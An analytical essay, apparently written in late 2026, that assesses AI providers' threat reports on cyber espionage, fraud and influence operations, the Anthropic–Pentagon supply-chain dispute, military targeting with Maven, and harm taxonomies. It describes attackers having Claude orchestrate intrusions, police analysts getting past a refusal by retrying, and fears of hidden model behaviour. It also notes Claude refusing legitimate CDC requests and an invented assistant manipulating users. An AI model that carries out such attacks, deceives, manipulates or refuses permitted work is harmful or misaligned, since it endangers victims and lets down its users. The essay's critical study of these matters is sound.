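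Anthropic describes one espionage operation whose motive remains unclear. The operators were Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, who studied foreign government networks, searched security products for unknown flaws and took students' data from an education company. Two were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a security company. They could have been working for the state, hoping to sell to it, or building experience for a career. The published evidence partly fits each explanation.

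What users say about their intentions is not a reliable guide either. In its biological cases, Anthropic observes that people who openly state a wish to do harm are often not very sophisticated, since a capable actor would hide it. A provider that searched for stated malice would therefore mostly catch the less capable actors. Stolen access makes malicious users even harder to identify. The hacktivist worked for a month through access stolen from paying customers, so the activity appeared under the customers' names, and a careless investigator could have blamed them.

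The claim about sophistication is plausible, but the cases don't establish it as a general rule. Anthropic picked them because they were notable. A fair test would take many attacks whose perpetrators are known and check whether investigators now guess wrong more often. Anthropic still uses technical evidence for attribution, and says that the Russian-linked operator's "tradecraft" and targets both fit Russian state espionage. So an attacker's particular habits may still help investigators identify them, even if apparent skill has become a poor clue.

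### The study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

The score adds up three components: the threat the actor poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such components, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. In an invented example with each component scored from 0 to 10, an inexperienced user with no bad intent accidentally gets the model to build a dangerous program. The case scores 0 for threat, 9 for the model's contribution and 6 for impact. Multiplication gives 0, but addition gives 15 out of 30. Guru and colleagues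 chose addition so that such a case would still attract attention. A high score therefore means a case is worrying, but doesn't by itself show malice or predict that an attack will succeed.

Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score, at 0.28 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Skill therefore accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an actor used was a similarly weak predictor, and it made no clear difference whether people used the chatbot, the programming tool or a direct connection to the model.

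Most accounts used AI for preparation, and 69% had it help develop tools such as malicious software. High-risk accounts also used it for hands-on work inside networks they had already entered. The clearest marker of a high-risk account was lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others in the same network. Only 54 accounts used AI for this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

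The highest-risk actors may also be the ones who let the AI link the stages of an attack, which Guru and colleagues call orchestration. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors used, but it received the maximum score of 100 because it had built a system in which Claude could carry out one stage after another and decide what to do next.

The scoring method may itself produce part of this result. Guru and colleagues say they give the highest weight to lateral movement and similar techniques, so the people who used them were likely to score highly. They removed skill from the score before testing how skill correlated with the rest, but they don't describe a similar correction for the techniques. The finding can help Anthropic decide which accounts to examine first, but it is weaker evidence about which actors go on to do the most damage.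 Establishing that would require information from the victims.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. The sample also includes only the 832 accounts with enough detail to analyse, and Anthropic may have become better at collecting detail on serious cases. But the accounts also showed somewhat less tool-building and more work inside networks, which is harder to explain by detection alone.

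### Propaganda and the problem of finding an audience

AI can help with every stage of a theft, but it can't make people read propaganda. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that influence campaigns could use AI to produce more content and translate it, but that AI did not solve their main problem, distribution. The 2026 reports largely support this view.

Anthropic rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Of the nine influence operations in its September report, it gives a rating for eight:

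| Category | Operations |
|---|---|
| One | 1 |
| Two | 3 |
| Three | 3 |
| Four | 1 |
| Five or Six | 0 |

A French advertising agency in Category Two used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, changing its politics to suit whoever was paying. Despite this volume, few real people seem to have responded. The operation in Category Four was run by a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic, who used Claude to write scripts for a radio station that already had listeners.

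OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two more campaigns. In one, Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators recruited local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the staff's own research. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them.

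The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these appear to have attracted little attention. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts.

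Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category Five, higher than any it had disrupted before. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign material. The campaign with the widest reach therefore depended heavily on human staff and existing news outlets, and its success should not be credited entirely to AI.

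The operators also had a reason to exaggerate their success in their own accounts, because they reported to a boss. OpenAI looked for outside evidence of the effects they described. Anthropic did some of this checking too, and matched one article written with Claude to a Telegram post that about 2,000 people had viewed.

Low reach doesn't always mean that AI was useless or the harm small. Anthropic sometimes bans an account before its campaign can find an audience. The scale also measures how widely content spreads, which is the wrong measure for an operation aimed at a few people. Supporters of an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude imitate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts, some of them inside Iran. They also compiled profiles of dozens of people there. The operation rated only Category Two, but a leaked profile could put someone in prison.

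### How far to trust the reports

Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They are useful for learning what attackers can do but are a poor guide to what attackers usually do. A rise in the number of cases wouldn't show that misuse is becoming more common, because a company can find more cases by hiring more investigators. The collection could also leave out the worst offenders, since a provider can only describe people it has caught.

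A provider also sees only part of each operation. The dating-app studio in Anthropic's fraud case used Claude for conversations, another company's model for suggested replies and a third model for pictures. More than 25,000 people talked to its invented personas, but no single conversation showed how the business made its money or that the app advertised its service as fully human. In influence operations, Anthropic cannot directly see what happens after the content is published. No provider monitors the use of open-weight models.

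Outsiders can check very little of this. Cybersecurity critics were sceptical of the 2025 espionage report, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Only Anthropic has the records it used to calculate the 80-90% figure. Its later report included some technical traces, such as web addresses the attackers controlled. Defenders can search their systems for these traces, which may confirm that an attack happened, but the traces don't show how much of it an AI carried out.

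Both companies also benefit from publishing threat reports, which make them look vigilant and advertise how capable their models are. In the 2025 report, Anthropic argued that it should keep releasing models that people could misuse in this way because defenders need the same abilities. That may be right, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument, since it justifies continuing to sell the models.

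Illicit distillation is the clearest commercial case, because its most obvious victim is Anthropic. The company attributes the largest campaign, of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to Alibaba. The same report covers biological weapons and the surveillance of dissidents, which encourages readers to see a dispute between competitors as a security threat. Anthropic says that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and that some of the Chinese companies passed their own users' private data to Claude. These are real public concerns, though readers have only Anthropic's account of the evidence.

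OpenAI's political interest is clearest in its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which opens with the company's mission to build "democratic AI". Some of the accounts it describes tried to stir up opposition to the data centres OpenAI needs. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* noted that the campaign achieved basically nothing. Publicity about such a campaign can still make ordinary local opposition look foreign, even if nobody at OpenAI intended that.

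The best reply to these doubts is that the reports include embarrassing details that a company interested only in its image could have left out. Anthropic says that Claude refused one request from Chinese police analysts but complied when they tried again, and that it helped in a related case across many sessions. Its safeguards also failed to stop much of the work on Iranian surveillance software. An operator who supplied Claude to virologists in unsupported countries was back within days of being banned.

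Some cases also have independent support. In 2023, journalists at Forbidden Stories described one surveillance company's product, which closely matched what Anthropic later saw the company's apparent representative building. Microsoft had separately reported a method that the Russian-linked spy used. Anthropic also links one operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates and another to a French firm, so it does not name only America's rivals. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the cases, but it does less to confirm their details, particularly how much the AI contributed.

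### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Much of the disagreement about these reports comes from expecting them to prove too many things at once. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about whether people will use an AI system for a particular malicious purpose. The last column of the table applies these questions to the threat reports.

| Stage | Question | What the threat reports show |
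|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do this at all? | Yes, for break-ins, surveillance software and propaganda |
| Performance | How well does it do it, compared with other tools? | Some results with AI, but none without it for comparison |
| Observed use | Do people really use it this way? | Some do, but nobody knows how many |

Plausibility is the easiest to establish, since it takes only one successful misuse. Before release, testers can look for one by trying to misuse the system themselves. After release, a single well-documented case is enough, as the hacktivist's case showed that one person could run a large campaign.

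Showing that AI improves an attacker's performance is harder, because it requires a comparison with what the attacker could do without it. Goldstein and Sastry describe an exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest four viruses or other agents that could cause a pandemic. Politicians and journalists took notice, but the exercise had not tested whether the chatbot was any better than a search engine, and later studies that did make such comparisons had less clear results. Threat reports also lack this comparison. The 2025 espionage group got into a handful of about 30 targets, but nobody knows how many it would have entered with its usual methods.

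Experiments can supply the comparison. In one that Goldstein and Sastry cite, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI, and the legislators replied to the AI's letters only slightly less often. Anyone who wanted to fake public opinion could therefore have saved most of the labour and lost few replies. For cyberattacks, researchers could give equally skilled teams the same practice network, let only half of them use AI, and record how far and how fast each team got. This would measure both much better than a threat report can, though a practice network doesn't have defenders whose jobs are at risk.

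Threat reports are most valuable for studying observed use, because experiments can't show what criminals choose to do. Goldstein and Sastry divide observed use into application, actor and frequency. Threat reports are strong on application. They show, for example, that propagandists use chatbots to write job contracts and reports to their superiors, which few people would have thought to test. The reports are less reliable on the actor, because attribution is difficult, and weakest on frequency.

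To estimate how often misuse occurs, a provider would have to examine accounts it had no reason to suspect. Anthropic came closest when it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have served harmful ends. A review of randomly chosen accounts would go further, but it would require inspecting the conversations of many innocent people. Goldstein and Sastry therefore recommend monitoring methods that protect privacy. Even then, investigators would count only the misuse they could recognise, and they could miss cases like the dating-app studio, whose conversations looked like ordinary role-play.

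## A commercial model in military service

The American armed forces use a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov. This is dual use in the older sense, where a technology has both civilian and military uses. Anthropic can read what spies and criminals type into Claude, but it cannot view the military's prompts. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out over who decides what the military may use Claude for.

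### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, and the facts it sets out were mostly undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

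In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to include the same wording in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

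Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about who would decide if the Pentagon later wanted to use Claude for either of the two purposes the company had excluded. No planned operation seems to have been at stake. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that, as far as the company knew, the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon did not intend to use Claude for either purpose.

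### The designation and the two rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation an hour later and added that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. The formal decision, made on 3 March, relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

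The department had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 2010 law (Section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or otherwise subvert it | Among other things, "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
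| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Designation set aside, 27 August | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September |

Judge Lin also found the president's order and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors unlawful. So the department can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run, but the wider boycott has no legal force while her ruling stands.

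The two courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violates the First Amendment. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit majority found instead that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length.

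Lin gave weight to the timing because the punishment came one day after Amodei's public refusal. But it also came on the day Hegseth's ultimatum expired, a date he had set before Amodei's statement, which makes the timing weaker evidence. The memo and the email are stronger evidence. An official who believed that a company might sabotage the armed forces would be unlikely to tell it two days later that a deal was close. Officials also later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its strongest model for finding software flaws. The refusal probably started the conflict, and anger at the company's publicity probably made the response much harsher than it needed to be to change suppliers.

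The D.C. Circuit majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion and deceit, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

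Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample for a forecast.

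### Reliability, rights and democratic control

Anthropic gave a different reason for each exception. It argued that current models are not reliable enough for use in weapons and that using them this way would endanger soldiers as well as civilians. Better models could remove this objection. Its objection to surveillance was based on fundamental rights, and that problem gets worse as models improve. Amodei told the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

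Suppose an agency can legally buy separate records of where phones have been and what their owners bought. A few analysts could never combine the two for a whole country, so nobody needed a law against it. A model could combine them in days, and each step would be legal. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" would therefore permit some uses that legislators have never considered. It would also permit whatever the government later makes lawful. For example, the main American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which the department can rewrite.

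The government's best argument is that a president answers to voters and the chief executive of a software company does not. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company embedding itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

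Michael said this veto was a practical worry. By his account, Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross either line. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic filed in court, this was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and he wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military. Still, no commander would want to call a supplier during a battle, and if Anthropic did propose this, the department had good reason to reject it.

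Democratic control is a better argument for changing suppliers than for punishing one. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company, and Hegseth said he had many others to choose from, so the department could have just ended the contract. The argument also assumes that the law already reflects what voters want, which Anthropic disputed in the case of surveillance.

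The government's technical case changed during the litigation. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. But once the military has a copy of the model, Anthropic can't change it or shut it down, and the government dropped the claim that it could. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into the next version. The D.C. Circuit found this argument persuasive because the military will need new versions, and each one reflects the training its provider chose.

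This fear has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial Claude it was using refused some legitimate requests, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new version, but Volkswagen's diesels showed that software can pass a test and behave differently afterwards. But every provider poses the same risk, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. A company planning secret sabotage would also be unlikely to announce its objections beforehand.

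At the hearing in May, two of the judges worried that the model was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both later ruled for the department, although unpredictability was also Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

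The dispute is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than its restricted release of Mythos, because the dispute clearly set its principles against its revenue. Anthropic refused after Hegseth had spelled out the threat, and later estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. But standing up to the Pentagon may also have attracted customers and staff, and the company's limits were narrow, since it had no objection to Claude helping to plan attacks as long as people made the decisions.

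### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers find and prioritise targets. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 and Google left after employee protests.

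Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

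These explanations are compatible. If a database still listed a building as military after it had become a school, software could summarise the database accurately and still propose the school as a target. The software would have worked as designed, and an officer who trusted it without looking at a recent photograph would have relied on it too much. If somebody had also sent a warning that nobody acted on, all three explanations would be true. An investigator would want to know how old the information was, whether Maven displayed its date, who received any warning, and what the officer who approved the strike had seen.

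Claude's role in the Minab strike, if any, is unknown. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know whether or how it had been used. That is credible because Anthropic can't see the military's prompts. Court filings that month showed that Maven had also used a government version of xAI's Grok during the war, so even proof that a language model had helped select the school would not establish which model it was. Maven also contains other software, so the published accounts do not show that any language model handled this target.

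Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. Anthropic risked billions over its ban on autonomous warfare, which depends on the distinction between a tool that summarises or ranks and one that decides. The ban would not have protected the school in Minab if Claude only summarised intelligence or ranked targets before the strike and an officer approved it, because that use would have been within the terms Anthropic had accepted.

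A ranking can also determine a decision that formally belongs to somebody else. Travel agents were free to sell any flight in SABRE's list, but they tended to sell the first one. An officer who approves targets from a ranked list may do the same, particularly under time pressure. At 1,000 targets a day, the military struck one every 86 seconds on average. Each target could have received more than 86 seconds of attention, because many people work at once. Twenty officers sharing the work around the clock would have had almost half an hour for each target, and five would have had about seven minutes.

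Readers would learn more from the number of reviewers and the share of proposals they rejected than from the statement that a human decided. Penda's clinicians often didn't follow the model's warnings, so the model did not decide for them. If officers approved nearly every target Maven proposed, they might have checked carefully and found the targets correct, or they might not have really checked at all. To tell these apart, someone could insert false targets during an exercise and count how many the officers caught.

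### Why the three labels fit badly

A government that bombs another country usually calls it defence, while the country it bombs calls it aggression. Both may be sincere, and both may use the same software to choose targets. Whether an observer considers the motive benevolent, self-interested or malicious depends on which account of the war they accept, and examining the AI cannot resolve that disagreement.

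The definition of malicious use doesn't settle military cases either. It fits extortionists, but it also fits any army that shoots at enemy soldiers, since the army chooses harm as a means. Taken literally, it would make an army repelling an invasion as malicious as the invader. To tell them apart, we need to ask whether the harm was justified, which the definition leaves out.

Lawfulness and motive are separate questions. International law has one set of rules on when a state may use force and another on how it must fight. A state that starts an illegal war for plunder might still attack only military targets, and a state defending itself might commit a war crime. Meeting a standard of "all lawful uses" therefore doesn't establish that a use is well meant, and a good motive doesn't make a use legal.

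Intent is more useful for judging a single strike. Nobody has shown that the United States meant to kill the children in Minab. If officers had no warning, the deaths were unforeseen, although the officers might still have been negligent. If someone knew the building might be a school and went ahead, that person accepted the risk of killing children. The reports of ignored warnings, so far unconfirmed, matter for this reason.

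Anthropic wanted military contracts and also believed that AI should help democracies defend themselves. Much of the arms industry probably has the same mix of profit and conviction. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. A single label for the motive behind a strike would have to cover the motives of the AI providers, the contractor, the officers and the government.

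### Safety training in the hands of a censor

Michael complained in the memo that Claude could contain "hidden biases", and Anthropic feared that a government could turn AI against its own citizens. Both were worried about who controls a model's behaviour. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that the methods for controlling it are themselves dual-use. Alignment is the work of making AI systems follow human intentions and values, but it does not specify whose. A provider can teach a model to refuse questions about making bombs, and a censor can use the same technique to make it refuse questions about a massacre.

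The table pairs protective uses at each stage of development with the paper's examples of censorship in China.

| Stage | Protective use | Use by a censor |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the text a model learns from | Remove unsafe or adult websites | Companies remove text that matches lists of politically sensitive keywords |
| Training the model to behave | Reward refusals to help build bombs | The regulator reportedly requires 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on ideology and criticism of the Communist Party |
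| Controls while the model runs | Block a dangerous answer before the user sees it | The chatbot Yi-large replaced an answer critical of President Xi with a refusal, presumably because of a filter |

Filtering the training text is expensive but has the deepest effect, because a model can't easily repeat what it never learned. Controls on a running model are cheap and quick to change, but their effect is shallower. Ball and Hackemann give the example of Grok, whose standing instructions xAI changed after Elon Musk objected to some of its answers. Grok then promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, and after a further change it praised Hitler.

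The examples leave little doubt that the methods transfer. An engineer can turn a filter for dangerous chemistry into a filter for dissent mainly by changing the examples it learns from. It is less clear how much alignment *research* helps a censor. China controlled newspapers and search engines long before chatbots, and a government can ban a foreign model. Western models also avoid some topics when people ask in simplified Chinese, even without being trained to refuse, because censorship has shaped the Chinese text they learned from.

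Alignment probably helps a censor most by making censorship more precise. A ban deprives a country of a useful chatbot, while careful training can remove the political content and keep the programming and translation. Changing Grok's instructions, for example, was crude and embarrassed the company, so better methods would have given Musk more exact control. Making refusals harder to evade stops both a bomb-maker and a dissident who has found a wording that gets past the censor. Ball and Hackemann nevertheless oppose stopping alignment research, because unaligned models can do serious harm too.

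If protection and censorship use the same methods, something else must distinguish them. Ball and Hackemann consider control of a model clearly abusive in two cases: when it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decision. A model's silence about the Tiananmen Square massacre is an example of the first, and a chatbot that secretly promotes its owner's politics is an example of the second.

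The first test is less decisive than it sounds because human rights law allows some limits on expression, including for national security, and censors routinely claim that exception. The second can apply to well-meant safeguards, because users of commercial chatbots rarely see the detailed rules or have much chance to contest a refusal. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" is roughly this objection. But the test also requires that the rule serve the powerful at users' expense, and a refusal to explain nerve gas mostly doesn't.

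It may help to ask whether a rule would still make sense if the rulers' opponents took power. Any government has reason to keep bomb instructions from its citizens, but a ban on criticising the president mainly protects the president. It also matters whether the model openly refuses or quietly distorts its answer, since someone who is refused can at least look elsewhere. A published rule can still be censorship, though. China, for example, has published its requirement that AI output reflect "socialist core values".

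Ball and Hackemann want independent auditors to see providers' training data and rules. They want researchers to build standard tests that can detect suppressed information without a provider's help. They also want competition, so that people can leave a model that censors. Competition would help least in countries where the state must approve every chatbot.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law makes the distinction harder to preserve. If a provider creates a security risk whenever it stops a model from performing some function, whatever the reason, then both a secret backdoor and an openly declared refusal to run autonomous weapons can count as security risks. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That provider would have a strong reason to remove any safeguard that an official disliked.

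## How such cases are classified and counted

One air strike can involve several actors with different motives, but a database of AI harms usually has only one field for intent. The entry depends on whose intent researchers consider and how they define "intentional", and they have made different choices on both.

### The TASRA decision tree

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms by who is accountable for the technology and what those people expected. It uses a tree modeled on safety engineers' fault trees, in which each branch tests one condition and the branches together cover every possible case. The tree applies only to society-scale harms from AI and algorithms more broadly, including harms to individuals if enough people suffer them. A person classifying a harm answers the questions in order and stops at the first "no".

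| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2, bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3, worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4, willful indifference |
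| Are they mainly state actors? | Type 5, criminal weaponization |

If every answer is yes, the case is Type 6, state weaponization.

The Type 1 example is a real event, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes. No single company caused it. Critch and Russell invented the examples for the next three types. In Type 2, a company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks. In Type 3, an email assistant learns that people accept its suggestions more often when it makes them nervous about offending their friends. The GPT-4o update went wrong in much the same way. In Type 4, a company's automatic tests show that it gains users by causing them problems only its products can solve. Employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing the strategy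 because it is profitable.

Critch and Russell's tree separates cases well by intent. Type 3 covers creators who did not foresee the harm, Type 4 covers those who foresaw and accepted it, and Types 5 and 6 cover those who sought it. Motive affects the classification much less. They mention profit and influence as typical goals in Type 4, but a terrorist and a fraudster would both come under Type 5.

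All five questions concern the people who created the technology, so they are hard to apply when somebody else misuses it. Critch and Russell's own example for Type 5 is a delivery-drone program that someone repurposes to carry explosives. Its creators did not intend harm, so a literal reading of the fourth question would put the case in an earlier type. One could call the person who adapted the drone a new creator, but that is harder to say of someone who only types a request into a chatbot.

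Critch and Russell acknowledge that a taxonomy can cover every case without being useful, as would happen if it sorted harms by whether they occurred on a prime-numbered day of the month. They chose accountability because it suggests where to intervene. A tree that omits users serves that purpose less well, because users are a large group.

### Entity, intent and timing

The most widely used scheme for incident data comes from a project led at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications and coded the cause of each in three ways:

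- Entity is whether a human or an AI system caused the risk.
- Intent is whether the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional).
- Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each field also has an "other" option for unclear cases. A separate taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. One domain is "malicious actors and misuse".

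Slattery and colleagues coded 34% of the risks as intentional, 35% as unintentional and the rest as unclear. These figures reflect what people have written about AI risk and don't measure how often each kind of harm happens.

"Intentional" covers any harm that someone expected to result from pursuing a goal, whether they wanted the harm, needed it or merely knew it would follow. The goal can be anything, including ordinary profit. Volkswagen's engineers expected their cars to pollute and an extortionist expects the victim to be afraid, so both harms are intentional. The scheme therefore groups harms that people seek with harms they accept, while the TASRA tree separates them.

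The entity field can also hide the people involved. The AI Incident Database's *MIT*, a summary of automatic classifications under this scheme, divides the same 988 incidents as follows.

| Entity | Incidents | Intent | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 699 | Unintentional | 560 |
| Human | 281 | Intentional | 416 |
| Other | 8 | Other | 12 |

Even if every incident in the "human" and "other" rows were intentional, they would account for only 289 of the 416, so the classifier must have attributed at least 127 incidents to the AI system while also labeling the outcome intentional. The database's example of an intentional risk is an AI that someone has programmed to deceive or to show bias. The goal in such a case is presumably the programmer's or the owner's, but the incident is recorded under the AI system.

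### The CSET intent field

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, designed another taxonomy for the same database. Two people classified each incident independently. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists three values for the intent field. "Deliberate or expected" means the system acted more or less as at least one of the people responsible for it expected. "Accident" means the harm arose because the system acted unexpectedly. "Unclear" means the evidence was thin or contradictory.

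Annotators using CSET's definitions classified 72 of 100 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as deliberate or expected. Under the MIT scheme, 42% of 988 incidents were intentional. The two sets contain different incidents and use different definitions, so the gap doesn't mean that either group classified carelessly. CSET's definition depends on whether the system's *behaviour* was expected, and MIT's on whether the *outcome* was. For example, a shop's recommendation software might promote diet pills as its owner intended and harm a customer with an eating disorder, which the owner never imagined. This case is "deliberate or expected" under CSET's definition because the owner expected the behaviour, but unintentional under MIT's because the owner didn't expect the harm.

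*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025), a later CSET brief, replaced the single field with six mechanisms. Three are intentional: systems designed to harm, misuse of systems against their developers' intentions, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: failures of the AI, failures of the people overseeing it, and "integration harm", in which a system does harm because of the setting it was deployed in. Hoffmann derived the six from more than 200 incidents, then checked them against a random sample of 200.

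Hoffmann classifies autonomous weapons, undressing apps and online marketplaces as "harm by design". The marketplaces, including Naver, Coupang and Amazon India, allegedly rigged their search results to favour their own products, as SABRE had done earlier. It is fair to call this intentional, but a count of "harm by design" cases combines killings, sexual abuse and unfair competition.

Hoffmann calls intent a spectrum and acknowledges that many incidents result from negligence or reckless disregard of easily foreseen harm. Telling these apart usually requires evidence from inside the organisation, and without it Hoffmann treats doubtful cases as unintentional. This is fair to the accused, but it lets a company lower the share of its harms classified as intentional by keeping its documents secret. Before the Civil Aeronautics Board obtained the airlines' files, a cautious analyst might well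 have classified SABRE's odd flight listings as unintentional.

### Intended purpose and misuse

The EU's AI Act avoids having to infer motives by starting from a system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", covers uses outside that purpose that may well result from people's ordinary behaviour.

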